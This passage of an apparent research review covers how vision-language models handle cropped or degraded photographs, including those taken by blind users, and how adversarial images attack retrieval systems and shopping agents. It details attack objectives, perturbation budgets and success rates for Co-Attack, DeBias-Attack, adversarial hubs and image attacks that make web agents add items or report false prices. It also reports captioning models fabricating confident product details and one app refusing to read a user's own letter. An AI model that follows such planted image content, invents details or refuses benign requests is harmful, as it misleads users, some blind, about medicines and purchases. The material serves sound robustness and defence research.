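UNK-VQA doesn't include cropping, and masking is only a rough substitute. A black patch shows that something is missing, and its outline may hint at what it was. But if the carton is cropped out of a photograph of a carton and a mug, the result looks like an ordinary photograph of a mug, so the model has to detect that the question mentions an object that isn't there.

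Later datasets list cropping as a reason not to answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) instructs models to abstain if crucial evidence is blurred, too small or cropped out. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) contains 926 unanswerable questions, 106 of them about something cropped or out of frame. These pictures come without uncropped versions, so they can't show how a model's answer changes when the evidence is removed.

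Removing the whole picture is a more extreme test, and several recent models fail it. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never explicitly refused a question when the picture was missing. Gemma-4-31B refused all questions in one category and 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 about counting. The commercial models in *Losing the Plot* also tried to answer questions that people could hardly have answered because the charts were so damaged.

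Researchers could test cropping directly by asking a model the same question about a whole photograph, a crop that contains the evidence needed to answer, and a crop of the same size that doesn't. The model should give the same correct answer for the first two images and decline to answer for the third.

### How ordinary edits compare with computed ones

Qiu and colleagues also tried computed attacks on retrieval, which allows a comparison on the same score. The next table gives the results for ALBEF, an older model, on COCO:

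| Edit | What changes | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 504.6 |
| Average of 17 ordinary edits | Picture | 438.3 |
| Zoom blur | Picture | 282.2 |
| Fast gradient sign method | Picture | 215.8 |
| Keyboard typos | Caption | 404.5 |
| BertAttack | Caption | 431.8 |
| Co-Attack | Both | 193.8 |

The computed image attack did more harm than any ordinary edit, though zoom blur came fairly close. For text, random typos did more harm than BertAttack. The typo test can damage many words at once, whereas BertAttack chooses words that fit the sentence, so the result doesn't make typos a cleverer attack.

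The difference between random noise and an adversarial attack is much greater relative to the size of the change. The Gaussian noise in this benchmark has a standard deviation of about 20 to 97 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and it reduced BLIP's CIDEr score by a quarter. Schlarmann and Hein's attack moved no colour value by more than one step, yet OpenFlamingo's score fell by 89%. The models differ, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

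Ordinary edits mostly remove information, so a model can still guess from the question. Even with the worst edit, Qwen3-VL-8B scored well above its accuracy without pictures. A computed perturbation can push a model's accuracy far below its no-picture level because it supplies false information. At 4/255, LLaVA-1.5 with its original encoder answered none of the VQAv2 questions correctly, although guessing without the picture would have got many right.

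## Photographs taken by blind people, and the captions they get

Blind people often photograph a tin, a letter or a medicine box to find out what it is, and they can't see whether the picture is sharp. According to *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), their photographs vary more in quality than those of sighted people. The photographs often have several flaws at once, whereas benchmarks usually add one flaw at a time to a good picture.

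### The VizWiz photographs

Much of the research uses pictures from VizWiz, a phone app whose users sent in a photograph, usually with a spoken question, and got a reply from a sighted person. Schlarmann and Hein also used VizWiz questions in one of the tests in which they attacked OpenFlamingo.

In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) collected ratings of 39,181 VizWiz photographs. They asked five crowdworkers per photograph whether it was blurred, too bright, too dark, badly framed, rotated or partly blocked, for example by a finger over the lens.

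In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) collected captions for the same photographs. Five people either described each photograph or rejected it as too flawed to describe. For 68.5% of the photographs, no one did so. A majority rejected about 9%, and all five people rejected 2.2%.

Most of the photographs were therefore good enough to caption, but that standard was easy to meet. A photograph captioned "a can of food on a counter" counted as good enough, although its owner may have needed to know which food it was. The instructions also told captioners to summarise any important text instead of copying it all, and 63% of the photographs contained text.

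Captioning models of the time did poorly on these pictures. Three models trained on COCO had CIDEr scores of only 19 to 20. Training on VizWiz photographs raised the scores to between 48 and 61, so unfamiliar content was part of the problem. Image quality mattered too. The best model scored 65.8 on photographs that all five people had captioned and 42.7 on those that three or four people had rejected.

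All three models scored higher on photographs that contain text, although none was designed to recognize it. Gurari and colleagues suspect that captions for such pictures follow a few simple patterns, such as "a box of … on …". If so, a model can score well without identifying what is in the box.

### Testing models on household products

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs could identify products in VizWiz photographs. They compared 729 photographs without visible flaws with 1,130 in which at least four of the five raters had reported the same flaw. Most of the people who originally captioned each photograph had been able to describe it, and the researchers removed any photograph whose product they couldn't identify with confidence.

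Garg and colleagues recorded the product, brand and variety in each photograph, such as kidney beans, Great Value and light red. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B then captioned every photograph. Four researchers judged all 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written them. A caption counted as correct only if it gave all the recorded details and contained no error that changed its meaning. They avoided automatic scores because a caption can closely match a reference and still confuse Coke Zero with Diet Coke.

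| Flaws | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
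| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

The two open models, Llama and Molmo, were about 12 percentage points behind GPT-4.1 on photographs without flaws, but 31 and 39 points behind on flawed ones. A test on good pictures would greatly understate the difference for a blind user. The difference matters to people who want privacy, because they can run open models on their own computers without sending photographs to a company.

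Blur was the most harmful single flaw for GPT-4.1 and Llama, bad framing for Gemini, and rotation for Molmo. Garg and colleagues also report the effects as changes in odds, which look larger than the changes in accuracy. In their statistical model, blur lowers GPT-4.1's odds of a correct caption by 94%, from about 61:1 to just under 4:1, which means accuracy falls from 98% to 79%.

Nearly 60% of the flawed photographs had more than one flaw. Garg and colleagues found that a second flaw usually did less additional harm than the first, but this depends on whether harm is measured in percentage points or odds. Compared with flawless photographs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with blur alone, 9 with rotation alone and 41 with both, which is more than the sum of the separate losses. On the odds scale, however, combining the two separate effects predicts an accuracy of about 34%,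 well below the actual 57%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better when bad framing was added to blur and rotation, but with so few photographs this may be chance.

A curved label alone made little difference in the test, although survey respondents had complained about curved labels on bottles and cans. In the flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 identified 77% of products with curved labels and 74% of those with neither a curved label nor a large block of text. Garg and colleagues report lower accuracy for the other three models when a label was both curved and full of text, but for flawless photographs this result is based on only nine pictures.

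The 75% figure is not an estimate of GPT-4.1's accuracy in everyday use. The test left out photographs that people couldn't identify, which would have lowered the figure, and many with milder flaws, on which the models would probably have done better. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the test.

The prompt also affected the kind of errors the models made. It contained instructions to give the brand and variety, and not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. The results therefore show how well the models could identify products, but not how often they would have warned the user about these problems without the second instruction.

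### What the wrong captions were like

Many of the wrong captions in the published examples are specific and fluent. For a blurred photo of a can of light red kidney beans, Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup. It also reported a Dole logo and a picture of strawberries on the label, which would make the mistake more convincing. Llama reported tomato soup, Molmo reported turkey chili, and only GPT-4.1 was right.

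When bad framing cut off part of a name, models often guessed the rest. One photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero showed the word "zero" but not "Sprite". GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, while Gemini, Llama and Molmo all called it Pepsi, so comparing those three models' answers would not have revealed the error.

Small changes in framing could determine whether a model identified a product correctly. All four models identified a box of Honey Nut Cheerios in one photograph. In another, which cut off more of the name but still showed the cartoon bee, Llama captioned it as Heinz baked beans and Molmo as Froot Loops. All four models failed on a blurred, rotated box of the cough medicine Mucinex when half of the "M" was out of view. Three of them captioned it correctly after a slight shift brought the whole letter into the picture.

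Llama and Molmo read the name on the Mucinex box as "Aucinex", while GPT-4.1 and Gemini got the name right but missed that the medicine was maximum strength. The second error may be harder to notice because the rest of the caption is true.

Captions judged correct could still contain wrong numbers. For one Cheerios box, GPT-4.1 gave a weight of 595 grams and Gemini gave 481. For the correctly identified Mucinex box, GPT-4.1 reported 14 tablets and Gemini reported 10. The judges accepted all four captions, although at least one in each pair must be wrong. Garg and colleagues also couldn't reliably check expiry dates or ingredient lists, so the accuracy figures don't cover some of the details that matter most for safety.

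### What people want from a caption

Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI tools to caption images. About three quarters used them at least weekly to identify products. The most popular tools were Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, which both use a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

Respondents wanted details that would let them choose between similar products. One wanted the colour of a lipstick and got every detail except that. Another learned that a can contained beans but not which kind. A third asked whether a package held pork chops or neck bones and learned only that it was meat.

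Respondents most often reported the error of an accurate caption that left out critical information, with an average frequency of 3.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Completely invented captions averaged 2.7. The survey probably understates invented details, because people can only report errors they notice. Someone who asked for a colour will notice that it is missing, but may never discover that a brand name is false.

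Garg and colleagues cite a study by Hong and Kacorri in which blind participants testing an app for recognising common foods detected only half of its errors, even after several attempts. This was possibly because many of the items had similar shapes and sizes. More than half of the survey respondents said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a product caption.

Some of the errors they did notice were dangerous. A tool identified canned pears as canned peaches for a respondent whose husband was very allergic to peaches. Another respondent received the wrong name for a medicine. A third noticed a mistake only because a prescription was lasting too long, and a call to the pharmacy confirmed it.

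Blind people can guard against wrong captions by asking a sighted person, but this can reduce their privacy. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% of respondents said they would mostly or always use only AI, while 53% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Privacy and safety conflict for a medicine label, which 45% said they would mostly or always read with AI alone. The respondents were unusually well educated, with more than 80% holding a degree, so other users may have different habits.

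### Trust in captions that users can't check

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, found that blind people placed a lot of trust in automatic captions. When an incorrect caption didn't fit the rest of a post, participants tended to imagine missing details that would explain the mismatch.

Trust also depends on experience with a particular tool. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, compare their results with their earlier diary study, which used a captioning model without a large language model. Users rated their trust in that model at only 2.43 out of 4 on average, and fewer than a third of its descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene.

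For the newer study, the researchers built VisionPal, an app that worked much like Seeing AI and ran on GPT-4o. Twenty blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks in late 2024. After taking a photograph, they received a one-sentence description and could ask further questions. The study collected 551 entries, each with a photograph, its description and any conversation that followed.

The first descriptions were very accurate, with no false details in 92% of cases. The answers to later questions were much less reliable. The next table covers the 549 questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photograph, and the 156 of these that asked the app to read text or graphics:

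| Result | All questions | Reading text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but true | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Declined to answer | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 4.0% | 6.4% |

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for plausible, helpful-sounding replies over accurate ones. They didn't test this, and the difference in task may explain much of the gap. A one-sentence description of a photograph can leave out anything difficult, whereas people often ask about the small detail that is hard to read. False answers included wrong addresses, cooking times and medicine doses, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

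Participants nevertheless gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5, and only 6% of completed entries got one of the two lowest ratings. These ratings apply to whole entries, so we can't compare them directly with the share of false answers. But low ratings typically followed errors that participants could discover at once. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the app answered no, but a friend nearby saw the mould. Without the friend, the participant would have had little reason to rate the answer badly.

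One participant gradually stopped checking the app's answers after many proved right. This is reasonable with a mostly accurate tool, but it makes the remaining errors harder to catch. All 20 participants were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Beginners without that advice might trust it more.

VisionPal sometimes declined to answer, usually because the content seemed sensitive. It refused to read one participant the personal details in their own letter, but read another participant's letter about salary payments in full. When text was unreadable, it tended to guess confidently instead of declining.

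### Warnings, new photographs and stated uncertainty

An app could warn the user whenever it detects a flaw in the photograph. In the test by Garg and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote 295 wrong captions, 284 of them for flawed photographs, so a perfect flaw detector would flag 96% of the wrong captions. But it would also flag 846 correct ones, so about three in four warnings would be unnecessary, and users might start to ignore them. These proportions depend on the mix of photographs in the test, which were selected by quality.

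Asking for another photograph can work, as the two pictures of the Mucinex box show, but 63% of the survey respondents already needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted. Two thirds of those who answered a question about the process said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Some had physical disabilities that made it difficult to hold the camera steady.

Users have mixed opinions of the guidance that apps give on taking photographs. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view. Of the 41 people who gave an opinion of the beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or had mixed experiences. Be My AI comments on a photograph after the user has taken it, and 26 of 47 people liked its feedback. Others said it told them the photograph was bad without explaining how to fix it. Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident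 that they knew why a photograph wasn't good enough.

VisionPal users asked for more specific instructions. For example, if a receipt is upside down, the app could tell the user to keep the phone still and turn the receipt. This seems more useful than a general warning about quality, but neither study measured whether such instructions make captions more accurate.

The evidence that a caption's wording affects trust is better. In an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, MacLeod and colleagues varied how captions expressed confidence. Captions that emphasised the chance of error made participants more likely to attribute a mismatch to a wrong caption than to missing details. Several VisionPal users also wanted the app to state its uncertainty, and one preferred a best guess with a caveat to no answer.

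Such wording helps users decide which captions to check only if the model is less certain when it is wrong, so hedging on every caption doesn't help. Garg and colleagues cite research showing that current VLMs struggle to express their internal uncertainty in words. They also cite a test on similarly poor images in which the best prompt for getting a model to abstain had an accuracy of only 0.78.

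Garg and colleagues suggest partial abstention, in which a model omits or marks only the uncertain details. Llama's caption for the blurred can of beans correctly gave the Great Value brand, so it could have kept the brand and marked the contents as unclear. GPT-4.1 did something similar with a blurred pot of Yoplait yogurt, marking the brand and variety as unidentifiable, although it also mistook the pot for an aluminium can. Gemini captioned the same pot as a Godiva chocolate. Both captions counted as incorrect, but Gemini's was far more misleading. A test of partial abstention would need to score false and missing details separately.

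### Errors and deliberate attacks

Both studies examined only errors in ordinary use, so they don't show whether anyone has attacked an assistive tool or planted false alt text (the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud).

Such attacks are plausible, but their difficulty depends on where the picture comes from. Attacks that carry over to commercial models have changed the captions of GPT-4o, which VisionPal ran on, but those attacks edited a digital file. When a blind person photographs a can at home, an outsider has no access to the file before the app receives it. The attacker would have to alter the can itself, for instance with a printed pattern that still worked despite blur, rotation and bad framing.

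A picture on a web page is an easier target because the attacker can perturb the file before anyone asks a tool to describe it. Someone who controls the page can write false alt text without having to fool a model. A sighted visitor might notice that the text and picture don't match, but a blind visitor would need a second description from a person or a captioning tool.

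## Perturbed images in search and shopping

Sellers control the pictures in their listings and publishers control those on their pages, so either can perturb a picture before a search engine or shopping assistant processes it. Someone who searches for a mug may then see an advertisement for shoes, with no sign that a perturbation caused it.

### How an altered picture changes the results

A search service can run a captioning model on each picture and index the caption as text. If a perturbation changes the caption of the mug photograph to "a bus on a city street", the picture can appear in searches for "bus" and may drop out of the results for "mug". The size of the effect depends on how much weight the ranking gives the caption compared with the title and the rest of the page. A dishonest seller can already write a false title, so a perturbation helps most when the service checks the seller's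 text against its own caption, because the false caption then agrees with the false title.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026) reports that product search works mainly by matching the text of a listing, while pictures strongly influence which item customers choose. It also adapts VLMs to extract attributes from listings. If a shop adds such attributes to its search index, a misread colour or brand becomes searchable text too.

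Other services rank pictures without captions, using an encoder such as CLIP and the cosine between each picture's vector and the query's. A perturbation can move a picture's vector towards those of queries the picture doesn't match.

Finally, a VLM may rank the results or choose a product for the user. The attacker then has to change how the VLM interprets the photograph, as in the attacks on captions and answers.

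### A changed score in a small gallery

Suppose a gallery holds four pictures, and a user searches for "a red mug beside a milk carton". One of the pictures is an advertisement for running shoes, which the seller has perturbed:

| Picture | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug and milk carton | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Blue cup on a desk | 0.26 | 2 | 0.26 | 3 |
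| Bowl of cereal | 0.21 | 3 | 0.21 | 4 |
| Running shoes | 0.01 | 4 | 0.39 | 1 |

The gallery is invented, but three of the scores are realistic. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports average cosine similarities measured on ImageBind, an open encoder for pictures, text and sound. The average was 0.311 between a picture and its true caption, 0.014 between a random picture and all the texts, and 0.392 between the paper's perturbed pictures and the test captions.

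A score of 0.31 is low for a correct match, but only the order of the results matters. The perturbation doesn't change the mug photograph or its score, yet the photograph drops one place. A user who looks at ten results will still find it, but an assistant that takes only the first result will get the shoes.

### Pushing the right picture down

Many retrieval attacks try to stop a search for a picture's caption from finding the picture. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) introduced Co-Attack, which edits the picture and the caption together because separate edits can cancel each other out.

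The two vectors can be pictured as points on a line, with the photograph at 0 and its caption at 1. Changing a word moves the caption to 3. An image attack designed only to move the photograph away from its starting point may move it to 2 or to −2. At 2, the photograph is one unit from the caption, as it was before either change, while at −2 it is five units away.

Co-Attack therefore edits the caption first, replacing one word, and then perturbs the picture with the new caption in view. For CLIP-type models, it solves

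max over x′: D(E(x′), E(x)) + 3 · D(E(x′), T(t′))

x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and t′ the edited caption. E and T are the image and text encoders, and D measures how much two vectors differ. The first term moves the altered picture's vector away from the original's, and the second moves it away from the edited caption's. For models such as ALBEF, which combine picture and text in a joint vector, Co-Attack moves the joint vector instead. The attack used a perturbation budget of only 2/255 and ten steps of projected gradient descent.

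The next table gives success rates on a CLIP model when captions served as queries for COCO pictures:

| Edit | Right picture loses first place | Right picture leaves the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 16.6% | 24.3% |
| Picture | 26.3% | 44.5% |
| Both, separately | 29.8% | 54.9% |
| Both, with Co-Attack | 32.3% | 64.7% |

Coordination helped most with pushing the right picture out of the top ten. On ALBEF, it made almost no difference to how often the right picture lost first place, which was 51.1% of the time with either method.

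A seller can't edit another person's query, so the effect of the picture edit alone matters more for search. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) tested Co-Attack's picture edit and word edit separately on a model other than the one used to compute them. When computed on ALBEF and tried on TCL, a similar model, the picture edit succeeded for 11.3% of text queries and the word edit for 20.4%. A picture edit computed on CLIP and tried on ALBEF succeeded for 5.8%.

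### Removing what belongs to the surrogate

DeBias-Attack is meant to improve this transfer. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, argue that a gradient reflects peculiarities of the surrogate model as well as the content of the picture. To show this, they computed perturbations on an almost meaningless picture, the average of all the pictures in the dataset, and added them to real photographs. The attack still worked on the surrogate, a CLIP model, and transferred fairly well to a related CLIP model but much less well to ALBEF and TCL.

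DeBias-Attack uses the average picture to estimate the part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate. It optimises one perturbation on the photograph and a reference perturbation on the average picture with fresh noise at every step. It then adds each perturbation to the photograph separately and computes two gradients, g for the main one and r for the reference. The corrected direction is

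d = g − 0.9 · c · r, where c = max(g·r, 0) / ‖r‖²

If g = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0), then c = 6/4 = 1.5 and d = (0.3, 4). The correction removes 90% of the component that g shares with r and leaves the rest unchanged. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, c is zero and nothing changes. The attack adds d to the gradient of the final perturbation, takes a step, and then uses the updated picture to choose a replacement for one word of the caption. The budget is 8/255.

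Yu and colleagues compared the attack with several others, including GLEAM, a strong recent method. The following table shows how often the right COCO picture lost first place for a text query:

| Computed on | Tested on | Co-Attack | GLEAM | DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ALBEF | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ALBEF | TCL | 73.0% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| ALBEF | CLIP, transformer | 62.0% | 78.5% | 86.3% |
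| ALBEF | CLIP, convolutional | 66.1% | 76.8% | 86.1% |
| CLIP, transformer | CLIP, transformer | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional | 58.1% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| CLIP, transformer | ALBEF | 37.0% | 71.2% | 77.3% |
| CLIP, transformer | TCL | 38.1% | 67.8% | 77.0% |

In the opposite task, finding the caption for a picture, edits computed on ALBEF succeeded 83.9% of the time on the CLIP transformer. DeBias-Attack has its clearest advantage when edits computed on one model are used against a different kind of model, which is what it was designed for. GLEAM does better when edits computed on ALBEF are used against TCL.

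These rates count only queries the model answered correctly before the attack, which may partly explain why Co-Attack scores so much higher here than in 2022. Some of the Co-Attack figures also look doubtful. With TCL as the surrogate, its published results on the two CLIP models differ by at most 0.2 percentage points between COCO and another dataset, Flickr30K, while every other attack's results differ by more than eight points. The table omits that surrogate.

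The correction accounts for only part of the attack's success. On Flickr30K, with edits computed on ALBEF and text queries given to the CLIP transformer, the attack succeeded 65.9% of the time without the correction and 73.3% with it. Removing the whole shared component instead of 90% of it lowered the rate to 69.5%.

DeBias-Attack also affects captions, so it could affect a text index built from them. On COCO, it cut a captioning model's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 56.3. Yu and colleagues also asked commercial models to describe attacked pictures in at most 50 words and reported success rates of 67.7% on Claude 3.5, 67.5% on GPT-4o and 62.4% on GPT-4o mini. But they counted an attack as successful if the CLIP similarity between picture and caption fell below the average for unaltered pictures. Roughly half of the captions of unaltered pictures would probably fall below that average too, so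 the excess over 50% is a better guide to the effect.

The attack's 10.5% success rate on BLIP-2, an open model, is hard to reconcile with this definition. It would mean that about nine in ten attacked captions matched their pictures at least as well as the average clean caption. Either the attack had little effect on BLIP-2 or the threshold was not what the definition implies. An older attack, SA-AET, had lower success rates on all five models, so the comparison between the two attacks is more informative than the rates.

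None of these retrieval results shows an irrelevant picture rising to first place. Sellers gain nothing by making their own pictures harder to find, and they can't normally edit a competitor's.

### One picture for thousands of queries

A hub is a picture whose vector lies close to the vectors of many unrelated queries. Some pictures are hubs by accident, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues looked for a way to turn any picture into one. Their attack takes a sample of queries, averages their vectors after scaling each to length 1, and moves the picture towards that average c:

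max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: cos(E(x + δ), c)

The attack works because captions lie much closer to one another than pictures lie to captions. On ImageBind, two random captions have an average cosine of 0.219. For a large set of vectors of length 1, the average cosine with their centre is about the square root of the average cosine between pairs, here √0.219, or 0.47. Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured 0.454. A picture at the centre would therefore match captions better on average than their own pictures do, since those average only 0.311. The perturbed pictures averaged 0.392, most of the way to the centre's 0.454.

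They computed each hub from 100 random COCO captions with a perturbation budget of 16/255, added it to a gallery of 5,000 pictures and tested it on all 25,000 captions. On ImageBind, one hub was the top result for 21,136 captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102. Across 100 such hubs, each was the top result for an average of 85.1% of captions at 16/255 and 62.8% at 8/255.

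The right picture ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it. It was in the top ten almost as often after the attack (79.8%) as before (81.0%), because a single hub pushes the other pictures down by only one rank. A seller with several hubs could fill more of the first page.

An advertisement that appeared in every search would soon attract attention, so someone selling running shoes would rather have it appear only in searches about running. An attacker can make a hub that does this by averaging only the relevant queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning. Hubs aimed at one cluster ranked first for every caption in that cluster and for 8.6% of all captions. Hubs aimed at a single word ranked first for 28.6% of captions containing that word and almost never for others.

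The attack appears to have computed and tested these hubs on the same captions. A stricter test computed the hubs from descriptions of video clips and tried them on COCO captions about the same subjects. Hubs aimed at clusters still ranked first for 91.1% of those captions. General hubs fell to 35.8%, so the attacker needs a fair idea of what people search for.

A defence called querybank normalisation keeps a store of typical queries and lowers the score of any picture that comes up for too many of them. It reduced the share of captions for which a general hub came first from 85.1% to zero. It did little against hubs aimed at one cluster, which still came first for 95.3% of the captions in that cluster. The defence also has to repeat its calculations when someone adds a picture, which takes a lot of computation for a large shop.

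Hubs transfer well only between closely related encoders. When hubs were computed on three models and tested on a fourth, they ranked first for about 76% of captions if one of the three had nearly the same image encoder as the target. The rate was 0.2% or less when the target was either of the two other models.

### A captioning model inside a shopping agent

A web agent is a system that visits pages and acts on them for a user, for example by comparing products and adding one to the cart. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked such agents in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a shop and a forum.

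Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in which the attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can change one of their own pictures by up to 16/256 per colour value. The picture takes up less than 5% of the agent's screenshot. The attacker might want the agent to report a wrong colour or price, add the item to the cart or leave a review, and a script checks whether that happened. They used only tasks that the best existing agent could complete without an attack, and they started the agent on the page with the altered picture. The success rates therefore don't account for the chance that an agent never reaches that page.

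Some of the agents use a small captioning model with public weights to describe each picture on the page. The main model, such as GPT-4o, then receives both the captions and the screenshot. The captions help the agent complete its tasks, but an attacker can use the captioner's weights to manipulate them. Wu and colleagues used projected gradient descent to perturb an image so that the captioner wrote text they chose. For agents without this captioner, they computed the perturbation on four CLIP encoders and relied on it transferring to the agent's model.

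| What GPT-4o receives | Captions that carry the attacker's text | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and captions from the open model | 92% | 31% |
| Screenshot and its own captions | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot only | – | 10% |

GPT-4o acted on about a third of the false captions from the open model. GPT-4V, an earlier model, was easier to mislead, and attacks on it succeeded 67% of the time. Removing the captioner from the GPT-4o agent cut the attacker's success by two thirds, though some of this drop occurred because the attacker had to use a weaker attack once no component had public weights.

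The size of the picture also matters. In a separate simulation without a web task, the CLIP attack succeeded 13% of the time when the picture was 128 pixels wide in a 2,048-pixel screenshot and had accurate text beside it. It succeeded 55% of the time with a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel screenshot and no accurate text. A phone screen that shows one large product photograph may therefore be riskier than a crowded results page.

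A seller could also write the misleading text directly into the listing. This succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4o, more often than any of the picture attacks. But picture attacks are harder for a moderator to notice and easier to pass off as an accident.

More elaborate agents were not reliably safer. In one design, a second model checks the result and can ask for another attempt. The attacker's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the checking model received a clean caption, but rose to 36% when it received the false one. Telling GPT-4o to trust the pictures over the text had no effect. Having it caption every picture separately and overrule conflicting text brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero. However, this defense requires many extra calls on pages full of products, and an attacker could switch to the CLIP attack, which had changed 38% of GPT-4o's own captions.

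### Product photographs and recommendations

A newer attack, WebMirage, appears far more effective on web agents. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), it succeeded on 85.4% to 96.2% of single steps across four agent set-ups. Three earlier attacks, including the one from Wu and colleagues, reached at most 18.4% under the same budget.

Those rates apply to page layouts that the attacker used when computing the perturbation. A seller on a real results page doesn't control which products appear alongside theirs, so success on unfamiliar layouts is a better measure of the threat. The attack may also be weaker when the user's request depends on a stated attribute, such as a babysitter's experience, than when the agent chooses by appearance.

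In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attack current commercial models in several ways, including by manipulating their product recommendations. They use ordinary projected gradient descent on several public CLIP models. In one example, a user asks which of the first three luxury watches on a page to buy, and the assistant recommends the middle one because its style and build look "more premium". The attacker does not need to control the question and can test several versions of the photograph in private before listing the product.

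A recommendation is harder to score than a caption because preferring one watch to another isn't clearly an error. The example shows that the attack is possible, but a success rate would have to account for how often the assistant picks the same watch from unaltered photographs. The rates of 22% to 100% that Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues highlight come from tests on mistaken identity and content filters, so they don't measure how often the attack changes recommendations.

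### Tests outside the benchmarks

Most of the evidence on search comes from COCO and Flickr30K, where the queries are full captions and the galleries hold a few thousand pictures. Shoppers type shorter queries, and a shop can also rank by title, price and past sales. A hub that ranks high only on vector similarity could have much less effect in a shop's search.

The hub study also tested a more realistic target, a sample image-search application from Pinecone, which sells a vector database. The attackers didn't have the application's exact encoder, so they used a public CLIP model as the surrogate. With 200 bird photographs in the gallery and other bird photographs as queries, a hub came first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. By chance, a picture would be in the top five for 2.5%. The software was commercial, but the researchers filled the gallery themselves and no customers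 were searching it.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested an attack called UnivIntruder on the live image search services of Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD, which take a picture as the query and return similar ones. The researchers submitted 100 perturbed ImageNet photographs and report that UnivIntruder was the only attack in their comparison to succeed on all four services. A shopper who saves a perturbed photograph from a web page and searches with it could therefore get the wrong products. The test perturbed only the query pictures, so it doesn't show that altering a picture in a service's index would raise it in other people's results.
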